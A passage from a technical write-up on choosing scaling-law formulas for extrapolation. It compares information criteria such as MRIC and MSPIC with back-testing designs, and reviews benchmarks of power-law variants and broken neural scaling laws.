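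*Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (2025) adds a third choice, how strongly to pull the estimates towards values set in advance. It derives its criteria from estimates of the prediction risk, and notes that maximum likelihood with normal errors minimises the one-step error even when the goal is to predict h steps ahead.

### Accumulated prediction error

Another approach is to choose the model with the lowest accumulated prediction error, without adding any penalties. To compute this error, the forecaster predicts each value from those before it, as in Dawid's running forecast, but adds up squared errors instead of log scores.

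Ing (2007), in *Accumulated prediction errors, information criteria and optimal forecasting for autoregressive time series*, studied a version that starts late. It ignores the errors from the first part of the series, a fraction δ of the data, and adds up the rest:

APE = Σ [x(i+1) − x̂(i+1)]², for i from δn to n − 1

Here x̂(i+1) is the forecast from a model fitted only to the values up to x(i). Ing showed that in large samples this rule behaves like an information criterion with a penalty per constant of about

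1 + log(1/δ)/(1 − δ)

For δ = 0.9 the penalty is 2.05, close to AIC's 2. For δ = 0.5 it is 2.4, and for δ = 0.1 it is 3.6. If the forecaster starts scoring almost immediately, δ is near 1/n and the penalty grows like log n, as in BIC. The starting point therefore matters as much as the choice between AIC and BIC.

Ing also found that how late scoring must start depends on how quickly the influence of past values fades with age. If it fades exponentially, any fixed δ gives efficient selection in large samples. If it fades more slowly, as a power of age, δ must approach 1. A long series still leaves enough forecasts to score, but with ten points and δ = 0.9, only one forecast counts.

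Ing's results concern one-step forecasts. To score forecasts at an intended distance of h steps, a forecaster can instead add up the errors at x(i+h). Each sum then has h − 1 fewer terms, and the score's equivalence with a known penalty no longer follows from Ing's proof.

### The misspecification-resistant information criterion

Hsu and colleagues addressed the case closest to scaling laws: a fixed, short list of models, all possibly wrong, and a forecast h steps ahead. They start with the expected squared error of a direct forecast from a model fitted to n observations:

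E[(y(n+h) − ŷ(n+h))²] = MI_h + L_h/n + smaller terms

MI_h is the misspecification index. It is the squared error that would remain with the model's best approximating constants for that h. L_h is the variability index, which measures the cost of estimating those constants. For a model with a single predictor x and direct forecast error e(t) = y(t+h) − β_h · x(t), it is

L_h = { E[x(t)² e(t)²] + 2 · Σ E[x(t) x(t+s) e(t) e(t+s)] } / E[x(t)²]

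where the sum runs over s from 1 to h − 1. With several predictors, the division becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix. The sum is there because forecasts of overlapping periods share the same shocks. Two errors that overlap carry less information than two independent ones, so the coefficient is less certain than n suggests.

For a correct model, errors at least h steps apart share no shocks, so it makes sense that the sum stops at h − 1. A wrong model's errors can stay correlated with its predictors for much longer. Hsu and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the extra terms cancel, because they appear once in the variance of the estimated coefficient and once, with the opposite sign, in the covariance between that coefficient and the next forecast error. The same formula therefore holds for correct and wrong models.

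The misspecification-resistant information criterion, or MRIC, estimates both indices from the data:

MRIC_h = σ̂²_h + (C_n/n) · L̂_h

The fit term σ̂²_h is the average squared h-step residual. L̂_h is L_h with sample averages in place of expectations. The forecaster picks the model with the lowest criterion value.

An unbiased estimate of the prediction error would need C_n to be about 2, the same factor as in AIC, because the fit term understates MI_h by about L_h/n and the prediction error exceeds MI_h by the same amount. MRIC uses a much larger factor. C_n/√n must grow without limit so that, when two models have the same MI_h, the penalty outweighs the noise in the fit term, which is of order 1/√n. Otherwise chance would decide between them. If the tied models are nested, their fit terms share most of their noise, and it is enough for C_n itself to grow without limit. C_n/n must also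 shrink to zero, so that the penalty eventually becomes too small to reverse a difference in MI_h. In their first simulation, Hsu and colleagues set C_n to n^0.6, which is 24 for 200 observations.

Under these conditions MRIC is asymptotically efficient, in the sense that the probability that it picks the model with the lowest L_h among those with the lowest MI_h tends to one as n grows with h fixed. This holds whether or not the true model is on the list. *Negative Moment Bounds for Sample Autocovariance Matrices of Stationary Processes* (Huang, Ing and Yu, 2023) extended the result to series whose volatility changes over time.

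### Where AIC and BIC fail

The simulation combines the series w with a second series:

y(t+1) = z(t) + w(t) + error

In the first setting, z is a one-lag autoregression with coefficient 0.3. The series z and w and the error each have variance 1. The forecaster must predict y from z alone or from w alone, so both models are wrong.

One step ahead, z and w are equally good. Two steps ahead, they still tie on fit, because both series have a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring values, so MI₂ is 3 − 0.3² = 2.91 for each. But L₂ is 3.09 for z and 3.84 for w, which makes z the better predictor. Three steps ahead, MI₃ depends on the correlation between values two steps apart, which is 0.09 for z and 0.545 for w. MI₃ is therefore 2.99 for z and 2.70 for w, so w ranks ahead of z.

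Hsu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each sample size and counted how often each criterion picked the better model:

| Steps ahead | Observations | Better predictor | AIC and BIC | MRIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | z | 51.5% | 66.8% |
| 2 | 3,000 | z | 51.4% | 79.8% |
| 3 | 200 | w | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 3 | 3,000 | w | 100% | 100% |

At two steps, AIC and BIC do no better than chance at choosing between the models, however long the series is. The models have the same MI₂ and the same number of constants, so only noise separates their scores. MRIC can also compare them on L₂. *A multivariate extension of the Misspecification-Resistant Information Criterion* (Díaz Rubio, Giannerini and Goracci, 2022) applies the idea to several series that share one predictor, and reports a similar failure of AIC and BIC in an example with two series.

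The failure adds little error. With 200 observations, choosing w over z at two steps raises the expected squared error by 0.75/200, or about 0.004, on a total of 2.93, an increase of about 0.13%. Choosing by the wrong distance adds much more. A forecaster who picks z for its two-step accuracy and keeps it for a three-step forecast has an error variance about 11% higher than with w.

AIC and BIC do well at three steps because Hsu and colleagues computed them from h-step residuals. They differed from MRIC only in the penalty, and MRIC's heavier penalty was a slight disadvantage with 200 observations. Huang and colleagues point out that if a single model has the lowest MI_h, comparing the models' residual squared errors is enough to find it in large samples. Most of the benefit of these methods therefore comes from measuring errors h steps ahead, and the special penalty matters when models are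 nearly tied.

Applied work also finds that the best model depends on how far ahead it has to predict. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) compared forecasts one, three and six months ahead for the 27 EU countries. Even for one country and one scoring rule, no specification was best at all three. One suspected reason is that uncertainty in some models grows as in a random walk, which may be too fast for the longer forecasts.

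### Putting the target into the criterion

MRIC uses past pairs at a given distance to assess predictions at that distance. MSPIC, the criterion in Yano and Komaki's *Information criteria for multistep ahead predictions* (2015), doesn't require such pairs, but it assumes that the forecaster knows where the targets lie, for example the points on a curve beyond the last measurement. It weights each error in the constants by its effect on the predictions at those points. An error in a slope, for instance, counts for more when the targets are far away.

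The method depends on two assumptions. First, the largest candidate model must include the true relationship, both over the observed data and at the points being predicted. Second, the smaller candidates may be wrong, but only by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the sample size. This second assumption, called local misspecification, keeps their bias comparable to the noise in the estimates.

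Yano and Komaki's first test involves less extrapolation than it appears to. They fitted sums of sine waves to 100 points and predicted up to 1,000 more, and MSPIC beat PIC, a similar criterion that ignores where the targets lie. But the true curve and all the candidates repeat with period one, and the data cover one whole period, so the targets repeat values that the data already covered.

Their second test does move targets away from the data. They fitted regressions with up to ten predictors to 50 points and shifted ten of the 250 targets by a distance λ. The scores below are averages of minus the log predictive density, so lower is better:

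| Shift λ | PIC (ignores targets) | MSPIC | MSPIC with bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −202 | −202 | −205 |
| 50 | −180 | 544 | −189 |
| 200 | 39 | 958 | −183 |

For distant targets, plain MSPIC did far worse than the criterion that ignores the targets, because its estimate of the bias there is very noisy and gets noisier with distance. Bootstrapping, which averages that estimate over resampled data sets, solved the problem. Knowing the target therefore helps only if the data can support an estimate of the error there. This result also comes from a test in which the full model was the true model.

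### From time series to scaling curves

The power law plus floor has the same form as a one-lag autoregression. If L(C) = E + a · C^(−α), then multiplying compute by r gives

L(rC) = r^(−α) · L(C) + (1 − r^(−α)) · E

This is a one-lag model with a constant. Each step multiplies compute by r, and the series approaches E. The pure power law has a constant of zero. For the autoregressive language model of Wang and colleagues, with a floor of 1.5 nats, the coefficient is 0.713 and the constant is 0.431 when each step multiplies compute by ten. Iterating the one-lag model from 10²⁰ FLOPs gives the same predictions as the formula with a floor.

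All of the theorems for MRIC assume that the series is stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and correlations stay the same throughout. Every pair of values h steps apart is then a sample of the same relation, so past pairs are a fair guide to the next one. A scaling curve is not stationary, because the loss only falls as scale grows. The relation between the loss at one scale and the loss at ten times that scale stays the same only if the formula is right.

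Suppose again that the curve with a floor of 1.5 is exactly true and the researcher uses a pure power law, which implies the same percentage drop in loss for every tenfold increase in compute. The true drop is 13.0% from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, then 10.7% and 8.5% over the next two tenfold increases. A direct forecast applies the observed 13.0% drop to the loss at 10²⁰ and gives 2.08 nats at 10²¹. The pure power law fitted to all five budgets gives 2.06, and the true loss is 2.13. Estimating the drop over the same tenfold distance as the forecast removes only about a fifth of the error, because the percentage drop shrinks between the observed pair and the target.

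The second obstacle is having too few pairs. A series of n evenly spaced points contains n − h pairs that are h steps apart. In *Forecasting Realized Volatility*, each direct regression uses the 1,000 most recent days for which the h-step target is already known. The seven dataset sizes of Großmann and colleagues double at each step, so they contain four pairs a factor of 8 apart, one pair a factor of 64 apart and none a factor of 100 apart. The budgets of Wang and colleagues also contain no pair a factor of 100 apart. Without any pairs, neither the fit term nor the variability term of MRIC can be computed.

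Even at distances where a few pairs exist, the conditions on C_n do little to narrow the choice, because they describe what happens as n grows and many values satisfy them. Hsu and colleagues used n^0.6 for linear models and n^0.8 for nonlinear ones. With eight points, the weight C_n/n would be 0.44 under the first and 0.66 under the second, so a close ranking could depend on which the researcher picked.

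Most scaling-law formulas are nonlinear in their constants, since the exponent and the floor enter together. Hsu and colleagues extended MRIC to such models by adding a term for the curvature of the formula, but selecting the better model became harder. In one of their nonlinear simulations, MRIC picked the better of two equally well-fitting models in 46% of samples of 200 observations and 64% of samples of 3,000. The extension requires smooth formulas and doesn't cover models that switch abruptly at an estimated threshold, so a power law with a sharp break at an unknown scale would need its own theory.

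MSPIC allows a trend and needs no pairs at the target distance, which would help with scaling curves, but it requires a formula general enough to contain the true curve at the target scale. Researchers who knew they had such a formula would already have avoided much of the problem of choosing among wrong ones.

The guarantees therefore do not apply to scaling laws. They hold as the number of observations at a fixed distance grows, but extra small runs add points to a scaling curve without adding any pair that spans the distance to the target. The principle behind the criteria still applies, so researchers should score formulas at the distance of the intended prediction, or as close to it as the data allow. In the example with z and w, the two-step errors did not show that w would predict better at three steps. Hsu and colleagues could find this reversal because a long series contains many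 three-step pairs. A researcher whose runs span a factor of 17 can check for reversals up to that distance, but has to assume that the ranking holds beyond it.

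## Testing a selection rule: fit, choose and score on separate runs

A ranking of formulas can pass every test that the data allow and still fail at larger scales. A small example without noise shows how. Let k be training compute in decades, so that adding 1 to k multiplies compute by ten, and suppose that the true loss is

L(k) = 1 + 3 · 10^(−0.25k)

A researcher measures the loss at k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and gets 4.000, 2.687, 1.949 and 1.533. Two formulas are on the researcher's list:

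- Form A is a pure power law, L = c · 10^(−sk).
- Form B has a floor but a fixed exponent, L = a + b · 10^(−0.5k).

Both forms are misspecified, because form A has no floor and form B approaches its floor with twice the true exponent. A power law with a free floor and a free exponent would match these points exactly, but in this example the researcher has not thought of it.

Fitting form A by least squares on log₁₀ L gives the line log₁₀ L = 0.585 − 0.139k. For form B, the researcher minimises the squared errors divided by L², so that equal percentage errors count equally, and gets a = 1.576 and b = 2.636. The table gives the size of each form's error in log₁₀ L. The first row is the root-mean-square error over the four fitted runs.

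| Decades beyond the data | True loss | A predicts | B predicts | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted runs | – | – | – | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1.070 | 1.603 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 1.169 | 0.777 | 1.585 | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 1.095 | 0.565 | 1.579 | 0.288 | 0.159 |

The two forms have the same number of constants, so AIC and BIC rank them by in-sample error alone. Both criteria favour A by about 5. A also predicts better one decade (10×) out, but B overtakes it at about 15×. This crossover distance depends on the error measure. By percentage error, A is still slightly ahead at two decades (33% against 36%) but behind at three (48% against 44%).

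Zhao recommends looking for systematic patterns in the residuals, and Zhao and Ren note that such patterns can reveal a changing slope or floor before anyone commits a larger budget. The residuals (measured minus predicted, in thousandths) are 17, −17, −18 and 17 for A, and −23, 47, 25 and −34 for B. Both patterns are curved, so both forms have the wrong shape. At the largest run and beyond it, A predicts too low a loss and B too high. The residuals therefore show the direction of each form's error, but not when A's error will become larger than B's.

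Some of this follows from theory. Form A's error eventually grows by 0.139 with every tenfold increase in compute, while B's can never exceed log₁₀ 1.576, or 0.198. If the true loss has a positive floor, a pure power law must eventually do worse than any formula with a positive floor, but knowing that the floor exists isn't enough to predict whether this happens at 15 times the compute or at a million times.

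A back-test might seem able to settle this. With four runs and two constants to fit, the researcher can make three:

| Runs fitted | Run predicted | Distance in decades | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0, 1 | k = 2 | 1 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| k = 0, 1, 2 | k = 3 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.084 |
| k = 0, 1 | k = 3 | 2 | 0.102 | 0.145 |

All three select A. The last one covers two decades, the distance at which B does better when the researcher forecasts from k = 3. But it starts from k = 1, where the floor makes up only 37% of the loss and leaving it out does little harm. By k = 3 the floor's share is 65%. The better form depends on where a forecast starts as well as how far it goes, so a back-test over the right distance can still select the wrong form.

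### Three sets of runs

In the example, choosing by fit and choosing by back-test led to the same formula. To find out which rule is better in general, a researcher needs curves where the rules disagree and a fair way to score their choices.

Many scaling papers fit formulas to one set of runs and score them on another. *RoboJEPA* (2026) studies models that predict how a robot's encoded camera view will change under a sequence of actions. It fits several formulas to 47 checkpoints of models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters and compares their average errors on 33 checkpoints of models with 4 and 8 billion. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* also includes held-out points in every plot of its fits. This design compares formulas fairly if the researcher chose them beforehand. It can't compare selection rules, because a rule that picks the formula with the lowest error on the held-out runs will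 always have the lowest error on those runs.

A fair comparison therefore needs a third set, farther out:

1. Fit every formula to the smallest runs.
2. Let the back-test rule choose the formula with the lowest error on a set of larger runs.
3. Let the in-sample rule choose by AIC or BIC, computed from both of these sets together.
4. Refit each rule's choice to both sets.
5. Score the refitted formulas on still larger runs, which played no part in any earlier step.

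Steps 3 and 4 give both rules the same information. If the in-sample rule used only the smallest runs, it could lose merely because it had less data. Refitting matters because a developer who used some runs to choose a formula would also include them in the final fit.

The *RoboJEPA* checkpoints would allow a small version of this test. A researcher could choose a formula using the 21 checkpoints with 4 billion parameters and score it on the 12 with 8 billion. But each step would only double the model size, and because the 12 checkpoints used for scoring are all the same size, they are closer to one test than to twelve.

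Longer forecast distances require a much wider range of scales. If the smallest runs span a factor of 17, as the budgets of Wang and colleagues do, then choosing a formula at a forecast distance of 10 and scoring it at another factor of 10 means that all the runs together must span a factor of 1,700. With a distance of 100 at both stages, they must span a factor of 170,000.

In the worked example, a rule can pass this test and still choose the worse form for longer extrapolations. If the researcher fits k = 0 and 1, chooses on k = 2 and scores on k = 3, both rules choose A, which has the lower error on the scoring run, one decade beyond the refitted data. Three decades beyond that data, A's error is 0.252 and B's is 0.186. A comparison between the rules would still record a tie, because both chose A.

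One curve is also only one case, so the two rules should be compared by the difference in error between the formulas they choose, averaged over many curves. Curves on which both rules choose the same formula add zero to this difference, so a large collection can contain little evidence if the rules seldom disagree. Curves from the same family of models tend to bend in the same way, so they should count for less than the same number of unrelated curves.

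### Rolling-origin back-tests

A single split gives only one forecast per formula at each distance. Forecasters can get more forecasts from the same data by moving the origin, the last point in the fit. They fit every formula to the data up to the first origin, predict the points beyond it, move the origin forward by one point and repeat. They then average the errors for each forecast distance. Tashman (2000) reviewed the design of out-of-sample tests and concluded that the results for a single series are more efficient and reliable when forecasters use rolling origins, refit the constants at each origin and include several test periods.

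With n evenly spaced runs, m runs in the first fit and a distance of h steps, there are n − m − h + 1 forecasts to average. If the first fit uses three of the seven dataset sizes of Großmann and colleagues, rolling the origin gives four forecasts at a distance of 2 (one step), two at a distance of 8 (three steps) and one at a distance of 16 (four steps). The forecasts share most of their fitted runs, so four forecasts give less information than four independent tests.

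Averaging over origins can hide a trend. In the worked example, form A's error one decade out is 50% of B's from origin k = 1, 69% from k = 2 and 93% from k = 3. A is well ahead on average, but its lead shrinks as the origin moves up. Real runs are noisy, and two or three ratios are weak evidence of a trend, but the shrinking lead is the only sign in the back-tests that the ranking will reverse.

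More data would not necessarily give a clearer answer. Suppose the researcher adds a fifth run at k = 4. Five runs allow six back-tests with at least two runs in the fit, over distances of one to three decades, and A has the lower error in all six. The margin is smallest when the first three runs are used to forecast k = 4, with errors of 0.142 for A and 0.144 for B. Form A also keeps the lower in-sample error. But after both forms are refitted to all five runs, B predicts better even one decade past the last run, with an error of 0.090 against 0.110 for A.

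Researchers must also decide whether to keep old points in the fit as the origin moves. A fixed window drops the oldest point each time a new one enters. In the example, fitting only k = 2 and 3 roughly halves both errors two decades out, from 0.177 to 0.090 for A and from 0.132 to 0.066 for B. The reversal remains, since A is still very slightly better at one decade and clearly worse at two. A two-point fit would also be much noisier on real runs.

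The distances in a back-test should match those of the intended use as closely as possible. *Sliding simulation*, a proposed procedure for forecasting time series, selects the method with the best out-of-sample accuracy at each distance, so it can use one method for next month and another for next year. On 111 series from the M-Competition, a large comparison of forecasting methods, it beat the competition's best method by a large margin. Like MRIC, it needs past forecasts over the same distance as the new one.

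The test should also match the type of extrapolation the formula will be used for. Videau and colleagues first held out corners of a grid of model sizes and data amounts, where the balance between the two is unusual. They then ran a separate test for what they call the operational case, in which developers have cheap runs and want to predict expensive ones. For this test, they held out 112 expensive runs and refitted every formula to the cheaper ones.

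Even a well-designed test may extrapolate only a short distance. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) compared its own formula with two earlier ones on two collections of runs. Its formula did best in leave-one-out cross-validation, which omits one run at a time, and on held-out runs with more compute. A further check used three new runs, which went up to twice the highest compute among the fitted runs. In the worked example, the form that fits better also predicts better at a distance of 2, so agreement between fit and extrapolation at that distance would be no evidence against a reversal at 15.

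### The case for using every run in the fit

Econometricians have debated for more than twenty years whether the benefits of out-of-sample comparison outweigh its drawbacks. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), Francis Diebold argued that they usually do not when the goal is to compare models, because simpler and more convincing full-sample methods exist and splitting the sample does not necessarily protect well against overfitting. His criticism is notable because he and Roberto Mariano created a standard test of forecast accuracy in 1995, which many researchers apply to such comparisons. He still recommends out-of-sample comparison for learning how models performed in particular historical periods.

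The objection to splitting the runs is that it wastes data, and the worked example shows how much noisier this can make predictions. Suppose that each log loss had independent noise with standard deviation s. When form A predicts the last run from the first two, its error would have a standard deviation of about 3.7s, because a line through two neighbouring points magnifies any error in them. With three fitted runs, it would be 1.8s. A long-range back-test fits few runs and extrapolates far from them, so noise can easily determine its result.

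*In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (Inoue and Kilian, 2002) measured this drawback for a related problem, testing whether one variable helps to predict another at all. With suitable critical values, the thresholds for declaring a result significant, in-sample and out-of-sample tests give false alarms equally often in large samples. But out-of-sample tests have less power, meaning that they more often miss a relationship that exists. Inoue and Kilian offered this as an explanation for why many economists had found relationships that were significant in the full sample but not out of sample. Those economists had concluded that the in-sample results were spurious.

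They compared a full-sample F-test with four out-of-sample tests, varying the strength of the relationship and using between 30% and 70% of the data for the first fit. The F-test had more power at every setting. A one-sided t-test had even more power, because it could use the direction of the effect that economic theory predicted. By the same argument, a researcher who adds a floor to a power law and sees no improvement on a few held-out runs should not conclude that there is no floor.

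Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, showed exactly where the power goes. Take two nested regressions, the larger with q extra coefficients. Fit both to the first fraction ρ of the data, predict the next point, refit, and continue to the end. Let T be the total squared error of the smaller model minus that of the larger, divided by the error variance. For one-step forecasts, errors of constant variance and small extra coefficients, T is close to

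W(all) − W(early) − q · log(1/ρ)

Here W is the Wald statistic, which measures how far the estimated extra coefficients are from zero relative to their uncertainty. W(all) uses the whole sample, and W(early) uses only the first fraction ρ of it. In simulations with 200 observations, the correlation between the two sides of this approximation was between 0.93 and 0.98.

The out-of-sample comparison starts with the full-sample evidence for the larger model and subtracts the evidence from the early data. The last term is a penalty for the extra coefficients. On average, it gives the same break-even point as the penalty Ing derived for accumulated prediction error. Starting the forecasts after 75% of the data instead of 25% reduces power as much as discarding about 42% of the sample. Diebold (2013), in *On the Wastefulness of (Pseudo-) Out-of-Sample Predictive Model Comparisons*, welcomed the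 result. It confirmed what had seemed obvious to him, because such comparisons effectively throw away the early observations.

Kilian and Inoue (2003), in *On the Selection of Forecasting Models*, studied selection directly rather than tests, and allowed every candidate to be wrong. They compared information criteria with simulated out-of-sample forecasts. For stationary series and under suitable conditions, they proved that information criteria find the best approximating model as data accumulate, while the out-of-sample method keeps a positive probability of choosing a model with too many constants. This is because, in Hansen and Timmermann's formula, the penalty for a fixed ρ stays the same however long the series grows, so chance can always outweigh it.

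Diebold (2017) describes work by Keisuke Hirano and Jonathan Wright, who found that bagging greatly reduces the inefficiency of sample splitting. Bagging repeats the whole procedure on many resampled versions of the data and averages the resulting forecasts. In Hirano and Wright's calculations, split-sample selection often did poorly without bagging and well with it. However, resampling four or five training runs gives few distinct data sets, and none contains a run larger than the originals.

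### What these results assume

The efficiency results depend on the data behaving the same way throughout. Inoue and Kilian assume nested linear models, predictors with a stationary distribution and errors that are unpredictable from the past. In the published version, *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (2005), they also consider dynamic misspecification and structural change when no relationship exists, and conclude that neither plausibly explains why in-sample tests find relationships more often. This addresses the concern that in-sample tests produce more false positives, but it doesn't show which of several wrong models will forecast better.

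Hansen and Timmermann's equivalence requires the average squares and products of the predictors to be about the same in every stretch of the data, though it doesn't require the model to be correct. On a scaling curve this condition fails, because the predictor is log compute, which is low in the early runs and high in the later ones. The later runs therefore lie on a different part of the curve, and a formula's errors there give information about its shape that an equal number of extra small runs would not.

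Kilian and Inoue's result in favour of information criteria also depends on stationarity, which scaling curves lack. In the worked example, AIC and BIC select A, which approximates the curve better over the sampled runs but predicts worse two decades out. Kilian and Inoue also found that when a series changes in a way the models do not include, both information criteria and simulated forecasts can select a model with a larger error than the best one available. A scaling curve that flattens beyond the fitted range causes much the same problem.

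The in-sample tests also have a different purpose from the developer's. Inoue and Kilian ask whether a predictive relationship exists, and point out that someone who wants good forecasts may do better with a misspecified model. In the example, the true loss has a floor, which a perfect test would detect, but the form without a floor predicts better one decade out than form B, which has one.

*Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) describes two methods for comparing forecasts. West's method compares models at the constants they would reach with unlimited data. Giacomini and White's method can compare them with constants estimated from limited data, including the resulting errors. The second comparison is more relevant to a developer, who has to forecast with estimated constants. Hansen and Timmermann accept that out-of-sample evaluation is useful for this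 purpose, although it still has less statistical power.

Misspecification therefore weakens the case for in-sample selection most when the forecast distance is long and the data are precise. The noise-free example has no estimation error, so fitting to all four runs has no statistical advantage. When the runs are noisy and the forecast distance is short, most of the error may come from the estimates, and the argument that holding out runs wastes data applies almost in full.

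### Searching over formulas

Held-out data is also useful when researchers try many formulas, because the more they try, the more likely it is that one fits well by chance. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, a reply to Diebold, simulated such a search. They generated 50 observations of pure noise and a pool of useless predictors, then fitted every regression that used a given number of those predictors. They measured how often the best regression beat the true model, which has no predictors, by a margin that would look significant at the 5% level if there had been no search.

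The chance of a false success in-sample rose from 5% to more than 70% when the pool grew to 25 predictors. Out of sample, the chance reached 5% only after a search through 4,845 regressions with four predictors each. The difference arises because estimation error makes a larger model look better in-sample and worse out of sample. AIC's penalty corrects for this gap, so a researcher who uses AIC has already removed part of the advantage of held-out data. Tests that compensate larger models for their complexity also reduce that advantage.

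This protection weakens when researchers reuse the same held-out runs. Inoue and Kilian point out that once a back-test is complete, researchers know how every model did and can revise the list before publishing. If they do, the largest runs have influenced the choice of formula. This is another reason to keep the third set of runs unused until the list of formulas is final.

Researchers can also try several split points and report only the most favourable one. Hansen and Timmermann report that this can raise a false-alarm rate from 5% to more than 20%. In scaling work, the split separates "small" runs from "large" ones, and few collections of runs have an obvious place for it. Researchers can fix the split in advance, or report how the formulas rank at every possible split, as in a rolling-origin test.

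Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results, and being more suspicious of a good forecast record when the same model fits poorly. This advice is sensible when chance is the main danger, but it can mislead when the formulas have the wrong shape. In the worked example, the formula with twice the in-sample error forecasts better two orders of magnitude beyond the data.

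## Single-variable scaling curves with the largest runs held out

In deep learning, the call to judge scaling laws by extrapolation comes mainly from a 2022 paper by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) had already recommended splitting the points of a learning curve, which plots error against the amount of training data, into one set for fitting and another for testing. Most papers still reported only the best-fitting constants. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argued that such constants may not be valid estimates, and published a new formula and a benchmark to test it on.

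Their main illustration is the image model described earlier, for which an exponent of −0.24 fitted best and −0.40 extrapolated best. The model's error is its failure rate on a new classification task, given ten labelled examples of each class. Five curves of the same form, with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40, nearly coincide over the fitted range but separate beyond it because their floors and rates of decline differ. Each doubling of the data cuts the error above the floor by 15% with an exponent of −0.24 and by 24% with −0.40.

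The held-out points lie at forecast distances of 2 to 4, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used those same points to identify −0.40 as the better exponent. A back-test within the first 500 million examples might not have produced that value.

### M3 and M4

The paper compares four forms, M1 to M4. M1 is the pure power law and M2 is the power law plus floor. M3 comes from work on machine translation. With x for scale, L for the error or loss, and positive constants b, g and p, it is

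L(x) = b · (1/x + g)^p

M3 is nearly a pure power law with exponent −p when x is much smaller than 1/g, and it levels off at a loss of b · g^p when x is much larger. It has three constants, like M2, but approaches its floor sooner. Near the floor, the excess loss is roughly proportional to 1/x, so doubling x roughly halves it for any p. Under M2 with an exponent of −0.3, doubling x cuts the excess by only 19%.

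M4 is the formula that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed:

(L − E) / (L₀ − L)^α = b · x^(−p)

E is again the floor, and L₀ is the error of random guessing. If α is zero, the denominator is 1 and M4 becomes M2. If α is positive, the right-hand side grows without limit as x shrinks, and the left-hand side can match it only if L approaches L₀. The curve therefore starts almost flat near L₀ and has an additional downward bend before it follows a power law towards E.

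Suppose a two-class classifier has a guessing error of 0.5 and a floor of 0.2, with α = 1 and p = 0.5. Over the hundredfold increase in data that brings the error down to 0.35, halfway between the two, the excess error falls with an average exponent of only −0.13. The average is −0.37 over the next hundredfold increase and −0.48 over the one after that. A researcher who fits M2 to the early part of this curve will mistake the slow start for a small exponent and predict too little improvement.

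Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed this in a simulation with the same guessing error and floor. M2 recovered the true curve only when they left out the small samples, while M4 recovered it either way. On real image models, M4 also gave steeper exponents than the other forms.

### The 2022 benchmark

The benchmark contains about 90 tasks, of which 72 are image classification tasks. These cover every combination of six networks, four datasets and 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per class. Five tasks come from machine translation, five from language modelling and ten from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models. M4 had the lowest extrapolation error on more than 70% of the image tasks. M2 and M4 performed similarly on language modelling, and M3 and M4 did about equally well on BIG-Bench.

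For every curve, the researchers fitted the formulas to data up to half the largest scale and scored them on the rest, so no forecast goes past twice the largest scale used for fitting. That range is too short to show a reversal like the one between forms A and B in the constructed example.

The split also makes it likely that fit and extrapolation will agree. M4 contains M1 and M2 as special cases, so it should fit at least as well as either. It also extrapolated best on most image tasks, so a researcher who chose by raw fit would usually have picked M4 anyway. The number of tasks overstates the evidence for this, because all 72 image curves come from six networks trained on one collection of images.

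### Broken neural scaling laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, used the same benchmark to test a more flexible formula. With one break, it is

L(x) = a + b · x^(−c₀) · [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁·f)

Here a is the limit that L approaches as x grows. When a is zero, the curve on log-log axes starts as a straight line with slope −c₀, bends around x = d (the break), and continues as a straight line with slope −(c₀ + c₁). If c₀ is 0.1 and c₁ is 0.3, a tenfold increase in scale cuts the loss by 21% well before the break and by 60% well after it. The constant f sets the width of the bend, from a sharp corner when f is small to a gradual change over a wide range of scales when f is large. If c₁ is negative enough, the second line slopes upwards, so this formula, unlike M1 to M4, can also describe performance that temporarily gets worse with scale.

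Each further break multiplies the power-law part by another factor of the same kind, with its own three constants. A law with one break has six constants and a law with two has nine. With no breaks, the formula is M2.

The broken law extrapolated best on 50 of the 72 image tasks (69%) and 15 of the 20 language tasks (75%). M4 was best on ten image tasks and no language tasks. These are the root-mean-square errors in log loss on four of the tasks:

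| Task | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | Broken law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 examples per class (large residual network) | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| Caltech101, 25 examples per class (small MLP mixer) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.165 | 0.193 |
| Translation, 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers | 0.262 | 0.038 | 0.089 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| Language modelling, 1.07 billion parameters | 0.0171 | 0.0017 | 0.0045 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 |

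The number of wins doesn't show how much the margins vary. M2, M4 and the broken law all predict the language model's loss to within 0.2% of the measured value, so the choice between them hardly matters at a distance of 2. On the first image task, the broken law's error is less than a quarter of M4's.

In the second row, the broken law's extra flexibility made its extrapolation worse. The pure power law extrapolated better on eight of the 92 tasks, five of them with MLP mixers on Caltech101. The broken law contains the pure power law as a special case, so it should fit at least as well if the search for constants is thorough. Fit and extrapolation can therefore disagree even at a distance of 2, although they seldom did in this benchmark.

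The errors of M1 and M2 are identical to three digits on 57 of the 72 image tasks, which suggests that the fitted floor in M2 was practically zero. Some of those curves may not have flattened in the fitted range, and the fitting method may also have contributed. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues minimised squared error in the logarithm of the excess above the floor, L − E. With noisy data this favours a low floor, because lowering E enlarges every excess and so makes each miss proportionally smaller. On most image tasks, the benchmark therefore gives little information about how well a power law with a substantial floor would predict.

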